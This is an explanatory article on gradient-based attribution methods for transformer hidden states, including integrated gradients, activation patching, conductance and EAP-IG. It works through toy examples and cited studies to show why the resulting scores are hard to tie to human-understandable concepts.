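# Gradient-based attribution for hidden states in transformers, and why its scores are hard to tie to real-world concepts

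## What are gradient attribution, a hidden state and a concept?

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. Each method takes the derivative of a chosen output, such as the score a language model gives to the word "Rome", with respect to the numbers that went into it, and uses that derivative to score each number. Researchers first scored the pixels of images, then the words of a text, and later the activations inside a model, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that the same methods apply to both inputs and internal representations.

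A score on a word is easy to interpret. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the words of questions for a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" sensibly scored high for numeric answers, but "charles" scored high for yes-or-no answers, and anyone who reads English can see that the model had picked up a bad cue. A score on an activation can't be interpreted this way, because an activation is a list of numbers with no word attached.

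### From a sentence to a hidden state

A good language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a learned table. In small models d may be a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands.

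A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The embedding is the first term of a running sum, and each block computes a vector from the current sum and adds it to the sum. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

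An attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head gives a weight aᵢⱼ to each position j up to and including i. It multiplies the residual stream vector xⱼ at each of those positions by a learned matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at i. A head can therefore move information from "Colosseum" to the later word "in", but not in the other direction.

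The MLP block works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the block's output as a sum over neurons, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …. Each neuron's activation nᵤ is the dot product of the stream with that neuron's input weights, passed through a nonlinear function. The activation scales a fixed output vector wᵤ, and the block adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream.

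After the last layer the model takes the vector h at the final position and computes one number for every token y in its vocabulary, ℓ_y = h · W_y, where W_y is a learned vector for that token. This number is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them, appends it to the text and runs again. (The account leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.)

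A hidden state is the vector that a model computes at one token position after a given layer. Lincroft and colleagues call it an activation, and Ferrando and colleagues call it a residual stream state. At the start of the stack, it is just the embedding of one token. By the end, the hidden state at "in" has to contain the information needed to predict "Rome", which is much more than the word "in" itself.

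Nothing in the architecture labels the coordinates of this vector. Because blocks read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, one could rotate every vector in the stream, apply the reverse rotation to the matrices, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The two-matrix case makes this plain. For any rotation O,

x W₁ W₂ = x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂

so the intermediate vector may be xW₁ or xW₁O and the output is the same. Coordinate 312 would then hold different numbers in two models that behave identically, which is why Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The argument is about what the mathematics requires, and trained models depart from it somewhat. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and provisionally blame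 the per-dimension normalisers in Adam, a standard training algorithm. A coordinate that training has made unusual still comes without a name.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have already written to the stream as it has dimensions, and about the same number will read from it in later layers. They expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

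The logit lens comes closest to a ready-made way of reading a hidden state. It applies the final step, h · W_y, to an intermediate hidden state and lists the top-ranked tokens. In one demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", taken after layer 20, gave "France" first and "Paris" third. This result is suggestive, but later layers may overwrite what the lens shows, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

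### Gradients and what they miss

Here F is the output of interest, and x₁, x₂, … are the numbers to be scored. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes as xᵢ changes and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. The main practical attraction of gradient methods is that backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

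Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier. If its score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image its score is approximately w · x + b, where x is the pixel values and w is the score's gradient at that image. They took the absolute value of each pixel's derivative (the largest of the three, for colour images) and called the result a saliency map. Where the map is bright, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. Using these maps, a network trained only on image labels located objects with a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for a winner with fuller supervision.

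For text, the derivatives are with respect to token embeddings, so each token has d derivatives, one per embedding dimension. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the token's score is usually the length of the vector these derivatives form.

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes. Suppose F = 5a + b, with a = 0 and b = 10. The derivatives are 5 and 1, so a looks more important, yet the whole output of 10 comes from b. Input-times-gradient corrects this by multiplying each value by its derivative, which gives 0 for a and 10 for b. For a token, the score is the dot product of its embedding and its gradient. Unlike a saliency score, it has a sign, so it can show that a word lowered the output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the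 output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model.

In other models it can fail completely. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), a function that rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is 0. The saliency score is therefore 0, and input-times-gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. But f(2) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so taking x away would remove the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, in the form 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that gradients break a requirement they call sensitivity: if an input and a reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should receive a nonzero score. (ReLU, a common component of networks, returns its argument when positive and 0 otherwise.)

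This failure is commonly called saturation, and it also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG, using sequences with only one of them as negative examples. In the sequence they display, input-times-gradient missed GATA, although the correct answer depended on it. Their own method, which compares each activation with a reference value, found both patterns. The underlying problem, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is that a gradient gives the response to an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing something or changing it substantially.

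### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient over the whole route from a reference input to the actual one. The reference, x′, is the baseline, and it stands for absence: a black image, for example, or a text whose embeddings are all zero. The score of coordinate i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is how much coordinate i changes from the baseline to the input.

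For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the point on the line is 2α. The derivative there is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in f, f(2) − f(0).

The IG scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. The rate at which F changes along the line is the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the IG scores. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly F(x).

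In practice, one replaces the integral with the average derivative at m points. With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 101, the score is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the total should equal F(x) − F(x′), so if it is far off, the approximation needs more points.

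The choice of baseline determines which change the score measures. If the baseline in the example were 1.5 instead of 0, the score would correctly be 0, because moving from 1.5 to 2 doesn't change the output. For language models, the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* list zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidates, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero vector is not a valid input to a text network, but defend its use by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

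The path is also a problem. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) take the word "good" in "the movie was good!" with a padding token as the baseline. Most points on the straight line between the two embeddings correspond to no word, so the method collects gradients at points where the model had no training. Sanyal and Ren bent the path to pass close to real words and tested it on DistilBERT, a small language model, with a set of film-review sentences. Removing the top-scored fifth of the words then lowered the predicted probability by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.25 for ordinary IG, so the straight line does make the scores worse, at least for words.

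Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a set of axioms that IG divides it in the canonical way, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) records that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example where F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. IG gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the line. A rival method from game theory gives each input 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Yet setting x₂ alone to zero would lower F from 1 to 0. A complete set of scores can therefore be wrong about the effect of changing one input, so the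 only way to learn that effect is to make the change.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard way to make such a change inside a model. One replaces an activation with the value it had in another run and watches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
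2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved, then repeat for the next activation.

Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt and inserted it at the same layer when the model processed "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

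Ablation is a simpler intervention that sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. A hidden state in the Colosseum prompt may encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact and that it concerns a particular landmark, and zeroing the state disturbs all three. A patch from a closely matched prompt changes the landmark while keeping the rest steady, and it tends to keep the model closer to states it produces in normal use. However, patching gives narrower results. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two people but miss any that deal with political leaders in general.

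The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for putting an activation from the normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into a normal run, which tests whether the original activation is necessary. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still wrong, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A alone restores the behaviour and noising A alone has no effect. Real transformers contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads take over part of the work, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect. A description of an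 activation's effect is therefore incomplete without the replacement value and the run that receives it, and so is a score that is supposed to predict that effect.

Patching needs a separate run for every replacement. A ten-token prompt in an 80-layer model has 800 hidden states to replace, and testing individual neurons would take many more runs. A single backward pass computes gradients for all 800 hidden states, so researchers would like to use gradient scores to predict the effects of patching, and use patching to check those predictions.

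### What counts as a concept

If the forecast is right, the patch at "Tower" establishes that the layer-20 state contains something that determines the choice between "Rome" and "Paris". It does not establish whether that something is the city, the country, the monument's name or a mixture, so we need a concept to say which.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with built-in concepts, define a concept as a pair. The first part is an activation, embedding or dimension that the model uses to produce its output and that people can modify to change its behaviour. The second part is a description that a person understands. In their own model, the description consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. A concept can be as broad as "sports" or as narrow as ranked-choice ballot counting, and it can be a matter of style,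 such as sarcasm. In every case, a person with the right knowledge can tell whether the concept is present in a piece of text.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers another definition, in which a concept is a hidden variable in the process that generates text, with values that correspond to attributes such as tense, sentiment or topic. Such a concept belongs to the text and would exist even if no model had learned it. A hidden state and a concept resemble what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation, which carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends this distinction to researchers who study networks. It suits attribution because a score attaches to the vehicle, while the reader wants to know the content. Finding the content is hard, and *Interpreting Language Models Through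 Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls assigning human-understandable meaning to model components a central problem. A common approach is to collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and have a second language model propose a description, such as "legal clauses".

Either half of the pair can fail without the other. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its score may perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the label would still mislead anyone who relied on it, for example to check a hiring model for bias. Conversely, a classifier may detect a concept from a hidden state with high accuracy even though the model doesn't use it.

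Any score on a hidden state therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the score predicts how the output changes when somebody changes the scored activation. Madsen and colleagues express this as a bound, |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ is the change the score implies and ξ is the tolerated error. Patching can test this for a given pair of prompts. The second question is whether a person can state what the scored activation means completely enough to rely on the description. Answering that takes evidence about what else the activation encodes, which neither a gradient nor a single patch provides.

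## How are gradient scores computed for hidden states?

Any layer splits a network F into two functions, F(x) = G(H(x)), where H maps the input to that layer's activations and G maps those activations to the output. The activations are inputs to G, and backpropagation already computes the output's gradient with respect to them on its way to the embeddings. To score a unit (one coordinate of a hidden state, one neuron, or the whole output of an attention head), an analyst also needs a baseline value for the unit and a rule for where to evaluate the gradient, and the methods differ mainly in this rule.

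A toy network shows the differences. Its input is a single number x, its hidden units are h₁ = 2x and h₂ = x, and its output is y = h₁ · h₂. At x = 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and y is 2. At the baseline x = 0, all three are 0. The derivative of y with respect to h₁ is h₂, and with respect to h₂ it is h₁. Transformers contain many such products. An attention head multiplies attention weights by vectors from other positions, and the MLP blocks of many recent models multiply two sets of activations.

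### Attribution patching

The cheapest method uses one gradient. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the separate runs of activation patching with a linear estimate. If h is the unit's value on the normal prompt and h′ its value on the altered prompt, then

score = (h − h′) · ∂F/∂h

with the gradient taken in the run that would receive the patch. For a vector, such as a whole hidden state, the product is a dot product. The formula is input-times-gradient with a baseline, applied inside the model.

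Nanda's example uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the bag. F is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". One forward pass on each prompt provides the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients. Each patch then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so directly patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, and Nanda puts the speedup at 30,000 times.

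In the toy network, with the gradient taken at x = 1, h₁ scores 2 × 1 = 2 and h₂ scores 1 × 2 = 2. Both scores are exact because y is linear in each unit, and setting either unit to zero lowers y from 2 to 0. With the gradient taken at x = 0, both derivatives are zero, so both scores are 0. This is also correct, since putting h₁ = 2 into a run where h₂ is 0 leaves y at 0. The first case is noising and the second is denoising. Nanda takes the gradient on the altered prompt, while *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) takes it on the normal one, so scores published under the same name can estimate the effects of opposite interventions.

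Scores add up within a layer, so the score of layer 7's attention output is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda warns that the scores of heads in layers 7 and 8 can't be added this way, because the later head may be passing on what the earlier one wrote. Since a real model is not linear in its activations, Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, then checking them by patching.

### Internal influence and conductance

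Two methods from 2018 average the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it at one. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) define internal influence. The analyst picks a layer, an output to explain and a distribution P over inputs, and the influence of unit j is its average derivative:

χⱼ = ∫ (∂G/∂hⱼ at H(x)) P(x) dx

If P contains a single input, χⱼ is the gradient at that input. If P covers all pictures of cats, χⱼ shows which units drive the answer "cat" in general. If P is spread evenly over the line from a baseline to an input, χⱼ is the average derivative that IG uses, without the factor for how far the unit moved. Computing χⱼ takes one backward pass per sampled input.

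Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier, by keeping only the units in one layer that were most influential for a given class. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaws, while the reduced one recognised 71%. A version that kept the most active units instead recognised only 21%, so a strongly active unit does not necessarily have much influence on the classification. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applied the measure to BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words, to explain, for instance, why it scores "is" higher than "are".

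Along the line from x = 0 to x = 1 in the toy network, the derivatives are α for h₁ and 2α for h₂, which average 1/2 and 1. So h₁ gets half the score of h₂, even though it moved twice as far. A score that ignores how far a unit moved can even have the wrong sign. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) show this with a unit h = −x that the network passes straight to the output. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1, but the unit's internal influence is +1.

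Their own measure, conductance, starts from IG on the input and keeps the part of the gradient that flows through one unit. By the chain rule, ∂F/∂xᵢ is a sum over the units of a layer, Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ). Conductance keeps the term for one unit h and adds up over the input coordinates:

Cond_h(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

In this form the method needs the derivative of the unit with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images because the computation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the obstacle with a little algebra. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which xᵢ changes with α. The sum of (∂h/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) over all i is therefore dh/dα, the rate at which the unit itself changes, and

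Cond_h(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(dh/dα) dα

We compute a unit's conductance by moving the input from the baseline to its actual value in n small steps. At each step, we multiply the gradient with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's value since the previous step, then add up the products. This takes n backward passes, which provide the gradients for every unit in every layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that as the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer traces a curve, and conductance is path-based IG along that curve. The method also works for transformers. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to cross-encoders, models that read a search query together with a document and score the match.

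In the toy network, h₁ changes at rate 2 and the output's derivative with respect to it is α, so its conductance is ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1. The other unit changes at rate 1 and the derivative with respect to it is 2α, so its conductance is also 1. The two conductances sum to the output, 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this property, called completeness, holds in each hidden layer separately. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 sets of scores that each sum to the same output, and adding scores from different layers counts that output more than once.

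### IG-activations

One can also leave the input alone and move the activation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, slide a unit from its baseline value h′ to its actual value h while the prompt stays as it is:

score = (h − h′) × (1/N) Σₖ ∂F/∂h, evaluated with the unit set to h′ + (k/N)(h − h′)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this version IG-activations. It is meant to estimate the effect of activation patching better than a single gradient does. For the flat-topped function min(h, 1) at h = 2 with baseline 0, attribution patching gives 0, while IG-activations approaches the true effect of 1 as N grows.

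When the unit is a single number, its integrated-gradients score equals its patching effect, given enough steps, because of completeness. But a patch takes one forward pass, while Marks and colleagues use N = 10 gradients, so the method saves computation only if many units share the same runs. They process units in parallel when none depends on another, as in a single layer, so the number of backward passes grows with N times the depth of the network. For the hidden states of an 80-layer model, that would be 800 backward passes.

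Computing scores for several hidden units in the same run can change those scores. Suppose the output is h₁h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. If h₁ alone moves from 0 to 2 while h₂ stays at 1, the derivative with respect to h₁ is 1 throughout, so h₁ scores 2. The same calculation for h₂ also gives 2. If both units move from 0 together, the derivative with respect to h₁ rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, and each unit scores 1. These scores add up to the output of 2, but neither equals the effect of patching one unit alone.

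### EAP and EAP-IG

Scores can also be computed for the connections between components. Every block reads the running sum in the residual stream, so every earlier component u has an edge to every later component v. To patch an edge, one changes u's contribution to v's input and leaves its contribution to all other components' inputs unchanged. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components.

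Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching to edges under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). With z for the output of u on the normal prompt and z′ for its output on the altered prompt,

score(u → v) = (z − z′) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

Because the input of v is a plain sum, the gradient with respect to it is the same for every component that contributed to it. Scoring all the edges for a pair of prompts therefore takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs and keep the top k edges as the circuit.

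EAP fails outright for one popular target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones, and it suits any task because it doesn't require the analyst to name a right and a wrong answer. On the normal prompt, however, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and so is every score. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings, e′ + (k/m)(e − e′):

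score(u → v) = (z − z′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v), evaluated at blend k

This is EAP-IG. It takes m backward passes, and Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient.

EAP-IG is similar to conductance, but conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change at that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradient over all steps and multiplies it by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues call the EAP-IG integral misspecified for this reason, and note that the two methods agree when a unit changes at a steady rate. The toy network's units do, so each of their edges to the output scores 1 under both methods. If h₁ were x² instead of 2x, the output at x = 1 would be 1. Conductance would then score the two edges 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 1, while EAP-IG would score them 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 5/6.

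Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled extension of IG to internal units, but recent benchmarks don't use it. Papers also use the name "IG" for different methods. In Arora and colleagues' main experiments, it means interpolating activations, while *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a formula that interpolates the input, as EAP-IG does.

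### Sharing out the output and changing one unit

The table lists the scores of h₁ and h₂, in that order, for the toy network and the variant with h₁ = x². We assume enough steps for the averages to be exact.

| Method | h₁ = 2x, output 2 | h₁ = x², output 1 | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or EAP, gradient at x = 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
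| Internal influence along the input path | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/3 | n |
| Conductance | 1 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | n |
| EAP-IG | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/3 | m |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | N per unit |
| IG-activations, whole layer at once | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | N per layer |

Scores of 2 and 2 sum to 4, twice the output, because both units are necessary for the product h₁h₂ and the sum counts it once for each. This is not an error, since removing either unit eliminates the whole output, and removing both has the same effect. Conductance divides the output among units that all change together, so it gives h₁ and h₂ scores of 1 each, half the output.

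These scores measure different things. Disabling h₁ lowers the output by 2, so a conductance of 1 would mislead someone who plans to disable it. But the scores of 2 and 2 can't show what share of the output came through each unit, because they aren't shares. EAP-IG therefore isn't always an improvement on EAP. For a single patch in the toy network, EAP is exact and EAP-IG is off by half.

When units are redundant, patching effects can instead be smaller than conductance scores. Let y = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), with both units at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either unit alone leaves y at 1, so both patching effects are 0, while conductance gives each unit 1/2. A ranking by patching effect would miss both units, although y falls to 0 when both are removed.

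No single list of scores could fully describe how the units in the toy network affect its output. The two units have four on-off combinations, with y = 2 if both are on and y = 0 otherwise. Both sets of scores summarize those four outputs. Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires intervening on every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes.

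The difference also appears in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues disabled filters of an image classifier one at a time and compared the drop in its top score with several measures. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, conductance 0.79 and internal influence 0.49. They call the 0.92 correlation an artefact because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient, but it is the relevant result for anyone who wants to predict the effect of removing one filter. Conductance was better at finding filters that tell classes apart. When they trained small classifiers on the five filters each method ranked highest for this, the accuracy over four sets of classes was 69% with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation.

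### The analyst's choices

Four choices besides the method affect the score. One is the target output. A unit that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 3 to the logit of "Rome" scores 3 if the target is the "Paris" logit, and 0 if the target is the difference between the two logits. Leino and colleagues found that, for pictures of cars and the class "sports car", the two most influential units of a middle layer picked out the wheel and the side of the car. When they changed the target to "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit picked out the hard top.

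The derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If gradient scores are computed from the probability, a unit with the same effect on the logit therefore gets a score about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Nanda prefers the difference between two names' logits, partly because anything that raises both equally cancels out. A fixed preference for "John", the more common name, doesn't cancel out, and was worth about 1 point compared with a total logit difference of 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this preference.

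The baseline matters as much. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on nearly every text and a derivative of 2. Its score is 6 against a baseline of zero and about 0 against a baseline of its average value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls zero an unprincipled baseline for neurons, because their default value may not be zero. Zero suits sparse features better, since they are zero on most inputs.

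As with patching, a baseline taken from another prompt limits the score to what differs between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", so a unit that detects that a verb should come next scores zero, however much the model relies on it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore fixes the counterpart of every prompt, on the grounds that the counterpart largely defines the task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG also require the two prompts to line up token by token. Ordinary text has no such counterpart, so Marks and colleagues use zero as the baseline there.

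The scores also depend on which token positions are included. In the John and Mary example, Nanda found by patching whole hidden states that the information about who gave the bag stays at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8. An analyst who scored only the last position in layer 4 would find almost nothing. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when all prompts follow one template, and otherwise sum a unit's scores over positions. If a unit scores +2 at one word and −2 at another, the sum is 0 and the unit drops out. Averaging over prompts also cancels opposite scores, unless one takes absolute values first, as Syed and colleagues do.

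A hidden state has d coordinates, and their scores are usually combined into a single number. Adding the signed scores gives the dot product of the gradient with the hidden state's difference from the baseline, which is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing the whole vector with the baseline. Adding the absolute values gives a measure of activity that doesn't correspond to any particular intervention. For coordinate scores of 3, −3 and 0.5, the signed sum is 0.5 and the sum of absolute values is 6.5.

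Another advantage of the signed sum is that, as a dot product, it stays the same if the residual stream is rotated without changing the model's behaviour, whereas the scores of individual coordinates can change. For example, if the difference from baseline is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), the coordinate scores are 1 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same vectors are (√2, 0) and (0, −√2), and both coordinate scores are 0. Whether the state has two important coordinates that oppose each other or none therefore depends on the basis, and the gradient doesn't help to choose one.

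### Two layer-wise methods from 2026

Conductance gives a complete account of the output at every layer. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, instead divides one account among the layers, to find out at what depth a model arrives at its prediction. The method uses p(h), the probability that the logit lens gives the target token at a hidden state h. It draws a path from a baseline vector through the hidden states of selected layers at one position, and credits each segment to the layer where it ends:

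score(Lⱼ) = ∫₀¹ ∇p(hⱼ₋₁ + a(hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁)) · (hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁) da = p(hⱼ) − p(hⱼ₋₁)

where hⱼ is the hidden state after layer Lⱼ. The second equality is completeness, applied to one segment. When one adds the segments, every intermediate term cancels, and the total is exactly the final probability minus the baseline probability. So an IG-Lens score is the rise in the logit lens probability from one selected layer to the next. The default version computes it by subtraction, without a backward pass.

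Nguyen demonstrates the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The word "capital" gets 0.96 of its probability by layer 12. For "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", the last segment contributes 0.59. Scores can be negative, as when layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" by 0.08. They also depend on the layers the analyst selects. Layer 12 was the earliest layer shown, so its 0.96 covers the whole change between the baseline and that layer, and adding an earlier layer could shift some of that score to the earlier layer.

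IG-Lens credits a hidden state only for what the final step can use directly, not for what later attention and MLP blocks do with it. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the state at "Tower" gets no credit for the prediction "Paris" at the last position, although patching showed that such a state can determine the answer. Nguyen accepts this as unavoidable for a method whose scores must sum exactly. IG-Lens gives one number per layer and position and doesn't divide it among coordinates. It is still an open question whether the layers it picks out are the ones that matter, which Nguyen plans to check by ablation.

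Mersha and Kalita (2026) introduce Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients in *Explainable AI*. This method includes the effects of later blocks. At each layer, it interpolates the hidden states of all tokens together, from a baseline to their actual values, and runs the rest of the network from each intermediate point. IG then gives each coordinate a score, and a token's relevance at that layer is the sum of its coordinates' scores. In the toy network, this step gives 1 and 1, as in the last row of the table.

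The method then combines the relevance with attention. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, multiplies it by the tokens' normalised relevance, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. It then normalises the rows and multiplies the matrices of all layers together. The final map has an entry for each pair of tokens. A setting λ mixes the attention-weighted relevance with plain relevance, but Mersha and Kalita use λ = 1 throughout, which removes the plain term.

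This takes a lot of computation, about 600 forward and backward passes per input with 50 steps for each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. On a set of film reviews, the map matched the words people had marked as reasons for the rating better than ordinary IG did. That agreement makes the map easier to accept, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than an image test, because a model may rely on words that people would not mark. In the image test, Mersha and Kalita deleted patches in order of their scores, and the area under the curve of the model's confidence was 0.215, against 0.346 for ordinary IG (lower is better).

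Both tests evaluate only the final map over words or patches, not the scores of the intermediate hidden states. The method also loses completeness when it combines the scores with attention. After the normalising and multiplying, the entries no longer sum to the change in the output, and Mersha and Kalita claim only approximate conservation. The final map also contains no information about individual coordinates, because the method sums over them in its first stage. Mersha and Kalita have so far tested the method only on encoder models such as BERT, which classify their input, and not on models that generate text.

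## When do the scores misjudge what a hidden state does?

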